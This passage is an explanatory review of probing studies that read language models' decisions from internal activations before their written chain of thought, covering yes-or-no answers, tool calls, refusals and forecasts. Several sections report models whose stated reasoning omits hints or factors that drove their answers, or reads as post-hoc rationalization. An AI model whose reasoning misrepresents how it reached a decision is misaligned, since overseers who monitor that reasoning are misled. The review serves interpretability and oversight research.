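# Reading a model's decisions from distributed internal activations before its stated reasoning

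## What is read from the model, and when

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. Because this text comes before the decision, readers tend to take it for the process that produced the decision. Researchers can test that assumption using the model's activations, the arrays of numbers it computes while processing text. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict something from the activations while leaving the model unchanged. If a probe can predict the final answer or action from activations computed before the first word of reasoning, then information about the decision was present before the model had written any argument for it. Several groups have obtained this result on open-weight models, whose published parameters let outsiders read the activations.

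Whether a model decides before it writes its reasoning matters because people rely on that reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. They estimated that 21.7% depend on the text as an account of the model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors or support a claim of safety. An early decision would change what the text is evidence of, but it would not make all of that work wrong, since reasoning can also check or overturn a first inclination.

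### From prompt to action

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example that shows the stages. A user types "play baby Shark" to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model. The only tool available is `set_volume`, which changes the playback volume. The model writes seven sentences of reasoning, concludes in the sixth that it cannot play the song, and then tells the user so. Its decision is not to call the tool.

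Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt contains the definition of `set_volume`, the user's sentence and markers that show whose turn it is. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the vector's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

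The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B has 36 of them with 32 attention heads each, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). An attention head moves information between positions: at each token it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. A head working at the end of the prompt could in this way bring together something from "play" and something from `set_volume`. The layer's feed-forward block then transforms each position separately and adds its own output. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which leaves out normalization steps, one layer does this:

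$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the summed output of that layer's heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its feed-forward block. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a running total:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a_i^{k} + f_i^{k}\right)$$

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one component adds stays in the stream unless a later component removes it.

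The residual stream after layer 20 mixes together everything the first 20 layers have added, whereas the output of a single head, captured before the addition, contains only that head's contribution. Researchers can read a decision from either. A component is a working part of the model (a layer, a head or a feed-forward block), and a site is one component at one token position. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and 36 feed-forward blocks, so each token has more than a thousand sites. A single-site probe uses one of them, and a pooled probe combines several. The components differ between models. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) examines Qwen3.5-4B, in which only eight layers have ordinary attention, with 128 heads in all. The other layers use a variant that needs less computation and compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size.

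After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the Qwen3 format, in which a pair of markers encloses the reasoning and the response follows the closing marker. If a user switches the reasoning off, the software inserts an empty pair of markers and the model responds immediately.

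The pre-reasoning position is the last token before the first word of reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues read activations at this position, at the start of the reasoning, at several points between 5% and 75% of its length, at its end, and at the first token after it, where the response or tool call starts. For models without special markers around their reasoning, the pre-reasoning position has to be defined another way. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and read the activations at the colon.

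Since attention heads draw only on the current and earlier tokens, activations at the colon cannot depend on anything the model writes afterwards. Researchers can therefore run a finished transcript through the model once and extract the activations at any position. But software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a tool call in one run and a refusal in the next. Both runs have the same activations at the pre-reasoning position, so even an ideal probe that reads only those activations will make errors on prompts where the model's behaviour varies.

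### How to build and score a probe

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) defines a probing classifier as one that maps a model's internal representations to some property of interest. To probe for tool calls, the researcher runs the model on many prompts and stores the activations $x$ at a chosen site for each run. The researcher labels each run from its transcript, with $y = 1$ if the model called a tool and $y = 0$ if it did not. The researcher trains the probe on some of the runs and tests it on others. Testing on separate runs is essential because a probe with thousands of inputs can fit a few hundred labels by chance.

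Cox and colleagues used 500 examples of each task for training and 500 for testing. Esakkiraja and colleagues divided their runs into five parts with the same share of tool calls in each, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position, sampling about every fourth layer.

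Most of this research uses one of two linear probes. Logistic regression gives each entry of the activation vector a weight, adds up the weighted entries, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the average of $-[\,y \log \hat{p} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{p})\,]$, a penalty that grows steeply as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero. In the "baby Shark" run, the probe of Esakkiraja and colleagues gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. They count a probability of 0.5 or higher as a prediction that the model will call a tool, so the probe correctly predicted that it would not.

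The difference of class means needs no such fitting. The researcher averages the activations of all training runs that ended in a tool call, averages those of all the others, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} x_i$$

A new run scores high if its activations point in the direction of $w$. Cox and colleagues measured this with the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) instead uses the dot product $w \cdot x$, with a cut-off halfway between the two projected means. Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for tool calls and (1, 2) for the rest. Then $w$ = (2, −1), and the midpoint (2, 1.5) gives a cut-off of 2.5. A new run at (1.5, 2) scores 1, so the probe predicts no tool call.

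Logistic regression and the difference of means perform similarly. On statements that are true or false, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression and a comparable linear method, and reasonable accuracies for the difference of means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found the two about equally accurate, but argued for the difference of means because the directions it finds have more influence on the model's output. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best separate the classes, and these can differ from the direction that represents the property itself.

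Papers usually report results as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some papers). This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to clinical testing, credits Hanley and McNeil (1982) with showing that the area is equivalent to a standard rank-based statistic.

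AUROC measures how well the probe's scores rank the runs, whatever the cut-off and however common tool calls are. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one run with a tool call and one without, in which the run with the tool call scores higher, with ties counting half. In an invented example of five test runs, the model called a tool in two, which the probe scored 0.81 and 0.34, and called no tool in the other three, which scored 0.52, 0.22 and 0.07. The run with the tool call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.34 against 0.52, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe classifies only three of the five runs correctly, which is no better than predicting "no tool call" every time, although that constant prediction has an AUROC of only 0.5. AUROC does not show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a tool call.

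### Four labels that are easy to confuse

What a probe reads from the model depends on the label it is trained to predict. The "baby Shark" case has four possible labels, and the table compares their values in the actual run with their values in a run where the model calls `set_volume` instead.

| Label | Model declines | Model calls `set_volume` |
|---|---|---|
| What the model will do | no tool call | tool call |
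| What is correct (can the tool play a song?) | no | no |
| Whether the model will be right | yes | no |
| What the model should do | no tool call | no tool call |

Here, a decision means the answer or action the model goes on to give, whether or not it is a good one. Esakkiraja and colleagues labeled decisions from the transcripts. Cox and colleagues labeled them from the model's final answers on yes-or-no tasks. They had shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so they converted each letter back into the answer it stood for.

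Whether a statement is true does not depend on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark use statements labeled true or false, and a probe can learn these labels from text without the model ever giving its own answer. *No Answer Needed* studies whether probes can predict if the model will answer correctly. Its probes use activations from after the question and before any output, in three open-weight model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A high score means the answer will probably be correct, but does not show what the answer will be.

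Esakkiraja and colleagues used requests from When2Call, their main test set, as prompts. The benchmark's designers labelled each request with what the model should do: call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it cannot help. Esakkiraja and colleagues instead trained their probes on what the models actually did.

The labels are easy to confuse because an accurate model's decision usually matches the correct answer. With chain of thought, Gemma 2 9B answered 89% of Cox and colleagues' sports questions correctly, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would match the model's decision about 89% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, any two of "the decision", "the correct answer" and "whether the model is right" determine the third. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained separate sets of probes for the option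 that a model eventually chose and for whether its answers were correct.

### Where the question came from

According to Belinkov, researchers began training classifiers on word representations in 2015 to find out which grammatical and semantic properties those representations captured. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who likened their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, their probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, so the class of the image became steadily easier to read with depth. Those probes classified an input the network already had, whereas Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to predict words that a language model had yet to write. After "Madison Square Garden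 is located in", GPT-J-6B continues with "New" and then "York", and they tested whether "York" could already be predicted from the activations at "in". Using a single layer at a single token, their best method recovered the word after next in just over 48% of test cases, against 20% for a baseline built on which words commonly follow each other. The test cases came only from passages where the model had predicted the next word correctly.

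Doubts about written reasoning grew over the same period. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, yet the explanations never mentioned the arrangement. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short and asked for the answer at once. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. They called reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. In later tests with hints planted in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1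 in about 39%, although Barez and colleagues note a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem. Omissions also turn up without planted hints. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. All of these experiments change a model's input text and compare its output, which can reveal that some of the reasoning made no difference but cannot locate the decision inside the network.

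## Decoding the decision before the first word of reasoning

Researchers have probed models' activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict answers to yes-or-no questions and decisions to call a tool. They have also run close variants of this test on refusals, the choice between tools, and forecasts. Many of the scores are above 0.9, but they depend heavily on the task, and a high score can have more than one cause.

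### Yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues tested five models trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason at length: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The four tasks they chose differ in how much written reasoning helps. "Anachronisms" asks whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as a man at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. "Social chemistry" asks whether an action is acceptable, and "sports understanding" asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. "Logical deduction" describes the order of objects, such as three books on a shelf, one relation at a time, and asks whether a further statement about the order fits the description. Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning.

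Cox and colleagues applied a difference-of-class-means probe to the residual stream at the colon, one layer at a time. For each model and task, they report the layer with the highest AUROC on the test questions. Using the same questions to choose the layer and to compute its score inflates the score, though the effect should be small with 500 questions.

The table lists these scores alongside each model's accuracy with and without reasoning. The last column comes from a separate test, in which Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed.

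| Task | Model | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by dots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Gemma 2 2B | 73.1 | 77.2 | 0.997 | 4 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 | 2 |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 77.6 | 67.2 | 0.988 | 14 |
| | Qwen 2.5 3B | 78.8 | 78.8 | 0.996 | 10 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 87.0 | 1.000 | 6 |
| Social chemistry | Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 81.2 | 0.996 | 2 |
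| | Gemma 2 9B | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 | 0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 85.8 | 85.4 | 0.993 | 2 |
| | Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.0 | 86.6 | 0.998 | 0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Sports understanding | Gemma 2 2B | 67.2 | 76.4 | 0.924 | 10 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 | 52 |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.4 | 74.2 | 0.808 | 32 |
| | Qwen 2.5 3B | 69.8 | 81.0 | 0.903 | 16 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.6 | 87.0 | 0.961 | 10 |
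| Logical deduction | Gemma 2 2B | 62.4 | 62.2 | 0.688 | 2 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 | 20 |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2 | 67.6 | 0.707 | 0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4 | 83.2 | 0.690 | 0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4 | 88.6 | 0.778 | 10 |

The AUROC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations, and close to 1 for every model on anachronisms and social chemistry. A probe that only detected the correct answer could not have scored this high everywhere. On anachronisms, the probe predicted Qwen 2.5 1.5B's decisions with an AUROC of 0.988. A perfect detector of correct answers would have reached roughly 0.67, because the model got only 67% of those questions right after reasoning.

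On logical deduction the scores are much lower, from 0.69 to 0.88. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answer during the reasoning on this task, and note that early readings are weakest where reasoning is most useful. On average across the five models, reasoning adds 9.7 percentage points of accuracy on logical deduction, about one point on anachronisms and nothing on social chemistry.

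The rule is only rough, however. Reasoning adds almost as much on sports understanding (9.4 points), yet four of the five probes there score above 0.9. The pattern reverses within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning and has the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest. Chance may explain part of this, since Gemma 2 2B gets only 62% of the logic questions right and many of its answers may depend on which words it happens to sample along the way.

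For the test with dots, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with "...", added "So the best answer is:" and let the model finish. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, so most of these answers did not need the written reasoning.

The dots and the probe results do not always match. On sports understanding, the probe predicts Gemma 2 9B's decisions with an AUROC of 0.956, but 52% of the model's answers change when the reasoning is removed. On logical deduction, only 2% of Gemma 2 2B's answers change, yet the probe's AUROC is just 0.688. A possible explanation for the second mismatch is that the model still processes several tokens after the colon when the reasoning is missing. Its attention heads can attend to the whole question at each of these tokens, so the model may work out an answer there that was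 absent at the colon.

In any of these studies, a probe can pick up a property of the question that the model will later use in its reasoning, even if the model could not yet turn that property into an answer. A high AUROC at the colon therefore shows that the outcome is predictable at that point, but not that the model has settled it. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer. They base their argument for a causal role on a separate finding that adding the probe's direction to the activations during the reasoning often flips the answer.

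An early answer can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite conclusion, between 52% and 78% of answers changed on the anachronism task, where the early readings were nearly perfect.

### Whether to call a tool

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length might make more of their decisions during the written reasoning. Cox and colleagues found some evidence for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its early AUROC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than for the other five models on the remaining tasks.

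Esakkiraja and colleagues obtained high early scores from reasoning models on a different kind of decision, whether to call a tool. They mainly used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with two benchmarks. When2Call has 3,652 multiple-choice requests, each with a list of available tools, and calling one is correct in about 57% of them. The other combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where a tool fits the request and one where none does.

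Logistic regression on a single layer at the pre-reasoning position predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the network, and the main results use layer 20. GPT-OSS-20B's decisions were also strongly predictable early in these experiments, at both medium and high reasoning effort. Its lower scores in the experiments of Cox and colleagues may therefore be due as much to the tasks as to its training.

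Some of these decisions are easy to guess from the prompt. In one example, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the tool list contains a function that finds hair stylists by city. The probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.9992, and most people would also expect one. Some When2Call requests come with an empty tool list, which makes a call very unlikely. In the BFCL set, requests with and without a suitable tool come from separate collections, so differences in style between them could also help a probe.

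A text-only baseline, a classifier that sees the words of the prompt but no activations, would show how well such cues predict the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one. Their scores show that the activations contain enough information to predict the decision, but we can't tell how much of that information is also available from the prompt's text.

They also measured how well the decision could be predicted from activations during the reasoning. Predictability fell sharply about 5% of the way through, recovered later, and was close to perfect at the end. They suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, perhaps as a way of checking the first inclination. The drop may also partly reflect the choice of position. Just before the reasoning, every run of a model is at the same marker, but 5% of the way in, one run may be at a verb and another at a comma, which adds variation unrelated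 to the decision. A weak reading at one token also doesn't mean that the model has lost the information, because attention heads at later tokens can still use the activations at the end of the prompt.

The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in more than 80% of runs. If both predicted a tool call for 57% of requests, the share in When2Call's labels, chance alone would produce about 51% agreement. The early prediction is therefore informative, but it changed by the end in up to a fifth of runs. Early agreement was lower for GPT-OSS-20B. When the two predictions differed, the reasoning may have changed the outcome or the early probe may have been wrong, and agreement rates alone cannot distinguish these cases.

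### Whether to refuse

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found a similar result for refusals, using more models. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, they gave 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts to Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Four other models, built to screen content, classified each final response as a refusal or not. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activations at the first reasoning token, after these were compressed to 100 dimensions.

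The probe predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on other responses, was 76% to 88%. When harmful and harmless prompts were scored together, the AUROC was higher, at 0.90 to 0.97. This is expected if models refuse harmful requests more often, because a probe can then score better just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

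This reading comes one token after the pre-reasoning position, when the model has already picked its first word, so Ri and colleagues trained a second classifier on that word alone. It scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on the combined prompts. This suggests that the first word does not reveal the decision, but the control does not test whether the words of the prompt do. They also trained probes at 20 positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the prompt. The signal was weak over most of the request and rose steeply near the end, so it was present before the model had written anything.

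They also compared responses with reasoning switched on and off, with 32 samples of each per prompt. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant overall, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Like the dots experiment of Cox and colleagues, this comparison supports the probe results without using activations. It suggests that for most of these prompts the written reasoning made little difference to whether the model refused.

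### Which tool to call

It is harder to predict which of many tools a model will call than whether it will call one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the choice of tool in 12 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over a few requests that needed that tool. They then labeled each new request with the tool whose average was closest to the request's activations by cosine similarity.

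Two differences from the previous experiments limit what this design can show about early decisions. The main prompts end partway through the tool call, at the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model does no reasoning between the reading and the choice. And the score measures how often the reading matches the tool labeled correct in the dataset, regardless of what the model then writes.

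On BFCL, the reading found the correct tool for 53% to 74% of requests in three instruction-tuned models. A small text encoder given only the user's request, without the tool list or the model's activations, reached 81%. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the reading was right 61% to 82% of the time, while the models themselves named the correct tool in only 2% to 10% of cases. The conference abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* concluded that base models encode the right tool before they can name it. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues now say that the activations may simply reflect what the request is about, since the text encoder does about as well.

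A better test keeps the topic fixed and predicts the model's own choice. Wu and colleagues recorded multi-turn conversations in which models handled airline bookings with 14 tools. Just before the model wrote a tool's name, a logistic regression probe predicted which one it would be, among the five to nine tools that each model used often enough. It was right 61% of the time for Gemma 3 4B, 66% for Gemma 3 12B, 71% for Qwen 3 4B, 73% for Qwen 3 8B and 89% for Qwen 3 14B. For every model, this was at least 32 percentage points better than always guessing the most frequent tool. In another run, the researchers replaced the tools' names with arbitrary codes, then trained the probe under one set of codes and tested it under another. Accuracy hardly changed, so the probe had not just learned to recognise particular names. The test sets were small, with 24 to 59 calls in the run with codes.

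In the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters, adding the difference between two tools' average activations to the model's activations switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. A model is more likely to call the wrong tool when a request is about equally close to two tools' averages. Using the difference in closeness to rank wrong calls above right ones gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these estimates are rough.

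On BFCL, the three instruction-tuned models wrote the correct tool in 90% to 95% of cases, but the probe recovered it in only 53% to 74%. The probe read the last layer at the last token, and the model computes the first piece of the tool's name from those same activations. They must therefore have contained the information needed to start the right name, but the probe, which compared averages, missed part of it.

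### Forecasts

In forecasting, the evidence for an early answer comes from the model's output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster, a pair of models with 8 and 32 billion parameters trained to predict real events. The questions are open-ended, such as which court will hold a hearing, and most prompts include retrieved news articles. An AI research agent made by the company Goodfire ran the experiments, and the authors gave feedback and reviewed the work.

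The probes predict whether a forecast will turn out to be correct, not what it will be. On the 8B model, probes that combine activations across the prompt reach an AUROC of about 0.76 before the reasoning starts. The confidence the model states after its reasoning does about as well, at 0.758. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) also trains probes just before the reasoning, but to predict whether the reasoning will argue for an answer suggested by a hint in the prompt.

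Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the 32B model's forecast itself was fixed early. They inserted an empty pair of reasoning markers followed by the tag that opens the answer, which forced the model to respond at once. They compared these forced answers with the model's usual ones, sampling each ten times per question. On the main test set, the forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer for 67% of questions. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78.

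A match on two thirds of the questions means more here than it would for yes-or-no answers, because a forecast can name almost anything. Not all of the remaining third is evidence that reasoning changed the answer, since two batches of forecasts made with reasoning would not match perfectly either. When Sarfati and colleagues sampled the 8B model repeatedly, 66% of runs gave a question's most common answer at the least random setting, and 30% did at the most random.

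Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. Its main effect, seen in 67% of questions, was to concentrate probability on the leading candidate. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in just 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer more confidently in 72%. The correct answer was usually not among the candidates, which suggests that the model lacked information that reasoning would not supply.

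### What separates easy cases from hard ones

The experiments on yes-or-no questions suggest that the number of steps a question requires affects whether its answer can be decoded before the reasoning begins. A model needs to connect two facts to notice that an iPhone does not belong at Iwo Jima. It has to combine several relations to place three books in order, and each step depends on the result of the one before. At the colon, the model has passed the question through a fixed number of layers. Each word of reasoning adds another pass, which can use what earlier passes produced. If the whole calculation needs more layers than the model has, the answer cannot be present at the colon, and no probe can find it there. This explanation fits the contrast that Lanham and colleagues found between science questions and algebra problems.

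A clear prompt also makes a decision easy to predict. Ri and colleagues caution that some requests are so unambiguous that a model can decide correctly without deliberating, so deciding early is not a fault in those cases. High scores on a benchmark full of such requests are weak evidence about difficult ones. A harder test would use requests whose wording reveals little about the decision. In one such case in *Why2Speak* (2026), probes still did no better than a text-only baseline three quarters of the way through the reasoning, although they were nearly perfect at the end.

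Similar tools are also hard to tell apart, so a probe that easily separates a weather request from a music request may be useless for distinguishing two ways to send a message. Wu and colleagues found that the average activations for `send_email` and `send_message` point in nearly the same direction, and adding the difference between them never switched the call. When a benchmark offered ten similar tools for each request, the reading was right in only 43% to 77% of cases across three instruction-tuned models, compared with 75% for the text encoder.

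Sarfati and colleagues measured difficulty before the model had reasoned at all. They took the eight likeliest forced answers, with probabilities $p_i$ scaled to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. It is 0.69 for two equally likely answers and 2.08 for eight. The researchers divided the 302 test questions into thirds by entropy. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the lowest third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the highest. The gain in the highest third is as large as in the middle third, although the paper describes reasoning as useful mainly in the middle one. Differences this small are uncertain with about 100 questions in each third.

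Low entropy was useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. A simple classifier, using the entropy and a few related measures, let the model answer immediately when the forced answer looked settled. This cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The reduction depends on recognising easy questions before the model starts reasoning.

### Frontier models

No leading laboratory appears to have published the same test on its own most capable models in 2026. The closest work, which Esakkiraja and colleagues cite, is a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. It found that Claude plans rhyming words before it completes a line of poetry. This is a somewhat different case, because no written reasoning comes between the plan and its result.

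Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on closed models. The largest model in the experiments covered here that probe a model's own decision before or at the first token of its reasoning is GPT-OSS-20B. These results may not carry over to larger models, whose decisions could be easier or harder to decode early. On sports understanding, the early AUROC in Cox and colleagues' experiments rises with size in both families, from 0.924 to 0.956 in Gemma 2 and from 0.808 to 0.961 in Qwen 2.5, which is consistent with larger models doing more of the computation before they write. But people give the strongest models longer and harder tasks, and a single pass through the layers may determine less of the decision on those tasks.

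## Why a single component can miss the signal

The early probes of Cox and colleagues and of Esakkiraja and colleagues each used one layer at one token, which was enough for many tasks. A low score from such a probe, like those on logical deduction, could mean that the model hasn't worked out its answer yet, or that the information is present in a form that one site does not reveal. The examples below that use heads A and B, sixteen heads, or two tokens are invented to show how the second case can happen.

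### Many weak signals

Suppose that each of sixteen attention heads writes a number that tends to be slightly higher when the model is going to call a tool. The numbers are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and $d$ is the gap between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations. To find the AUROC of one head, take a random run with a tool call and a random run without one. The difference between their scores is $d$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ because each run adds its own noise. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore

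$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A head with $d$ = 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.64.

If the noise in the sixteen heads is independent, adding their outputs multiplies the gap by 16 but the noise by only 4. The total has $d$ = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. A researcher who probed the heads one at a time would get sixteen mediocre results and might conclude that the decision was barely present in the activations.

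Independence is a generous assumption, since the heads of a model all process the same prompt and later heads use what earlier ones wrote. If the noise in every pair of heads has correlation $\rho$, the sum of $n$ heads has a separation of

$$d_n = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.3, sixteen heads reach only $d$ = 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.73. Adding more heads of the same kind would hardly help, because $d_n$ cannot exceed $d/\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.91 here and corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74. The benefit of pooling depends at least as much on how much noise the components share as on how many components there are.

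A signal can also be spread over the entries of one activation vector. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Probes using 200 selected entries, about 5% of the vector, reached 98.3% of the full vector's AUROC. But when the researchers repeated the selection on different parts of the data, only four of the top 20 entries appeared every time. Many entries carried similar information, so no small group was necessary.

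### Noise that another component can remove

A component that is useless on its own can still make a probe much better. Suppose head A writes a signal (1 before a tool call and 0 otherwise) plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Head B writes the same noise but no signal. The noise could come from anything that affects both heads but not the decision, such as the length of the request.

In one run with a tool call, the noise is −1.7, so head A writes −0.7 and head B writes −1.7. In a run without a call, the noise is 1.2 and both heads write 1.2. Head A ranks the two runs in the wrong order, but A minus B is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Over many runs, A has an AUROC of 0.64, B has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, and A minus B has an AUROC of 1.

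Shared noise lowered the pooled score of the sixteen heads because all of them also carried the signal. Here it helps, because B carries the noise without the signal. A linear probe trained on both heads can learn to give B a negative weight, which subtracts the shared noise. But if a researcher ranks the heads by their individual scores and pools only the best, B will be one of the first heads excluded.

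*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a model with one layer and two heads that splits information in a related way. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the correct name, here "Mary". One head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the other's points mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name. A probe on the first head's output could identify the candidate names but would give little information about which is correct. This case is milder than the invented one because the second head's output already distinguishes the names.

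### Interactions

Sometimes the decision depends on two facts together, and neither predicts it alone. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete sentences with "able" or "unable". One pair is "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team" and "She breaks rules, yet she was able to join the team". After a favourable first clause, such as "John studied hard", "so" calls for "able" and "yet" calls for "unable".

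Suppose head A writes 1 for "yet" and 0 for "so", and head B writes 1 for an unfavourable first clause and 0 for a favourable one. The four combinations are equally common.

| Conjunction | First clause | Head A | Head B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | favourable | 0 | 0 | able |
| yet | favourable | 1 | 0 | unable |
| so | unfavourable | 0 | 1 | unable |
| yet | unfavourable | 1 | 1 | able |

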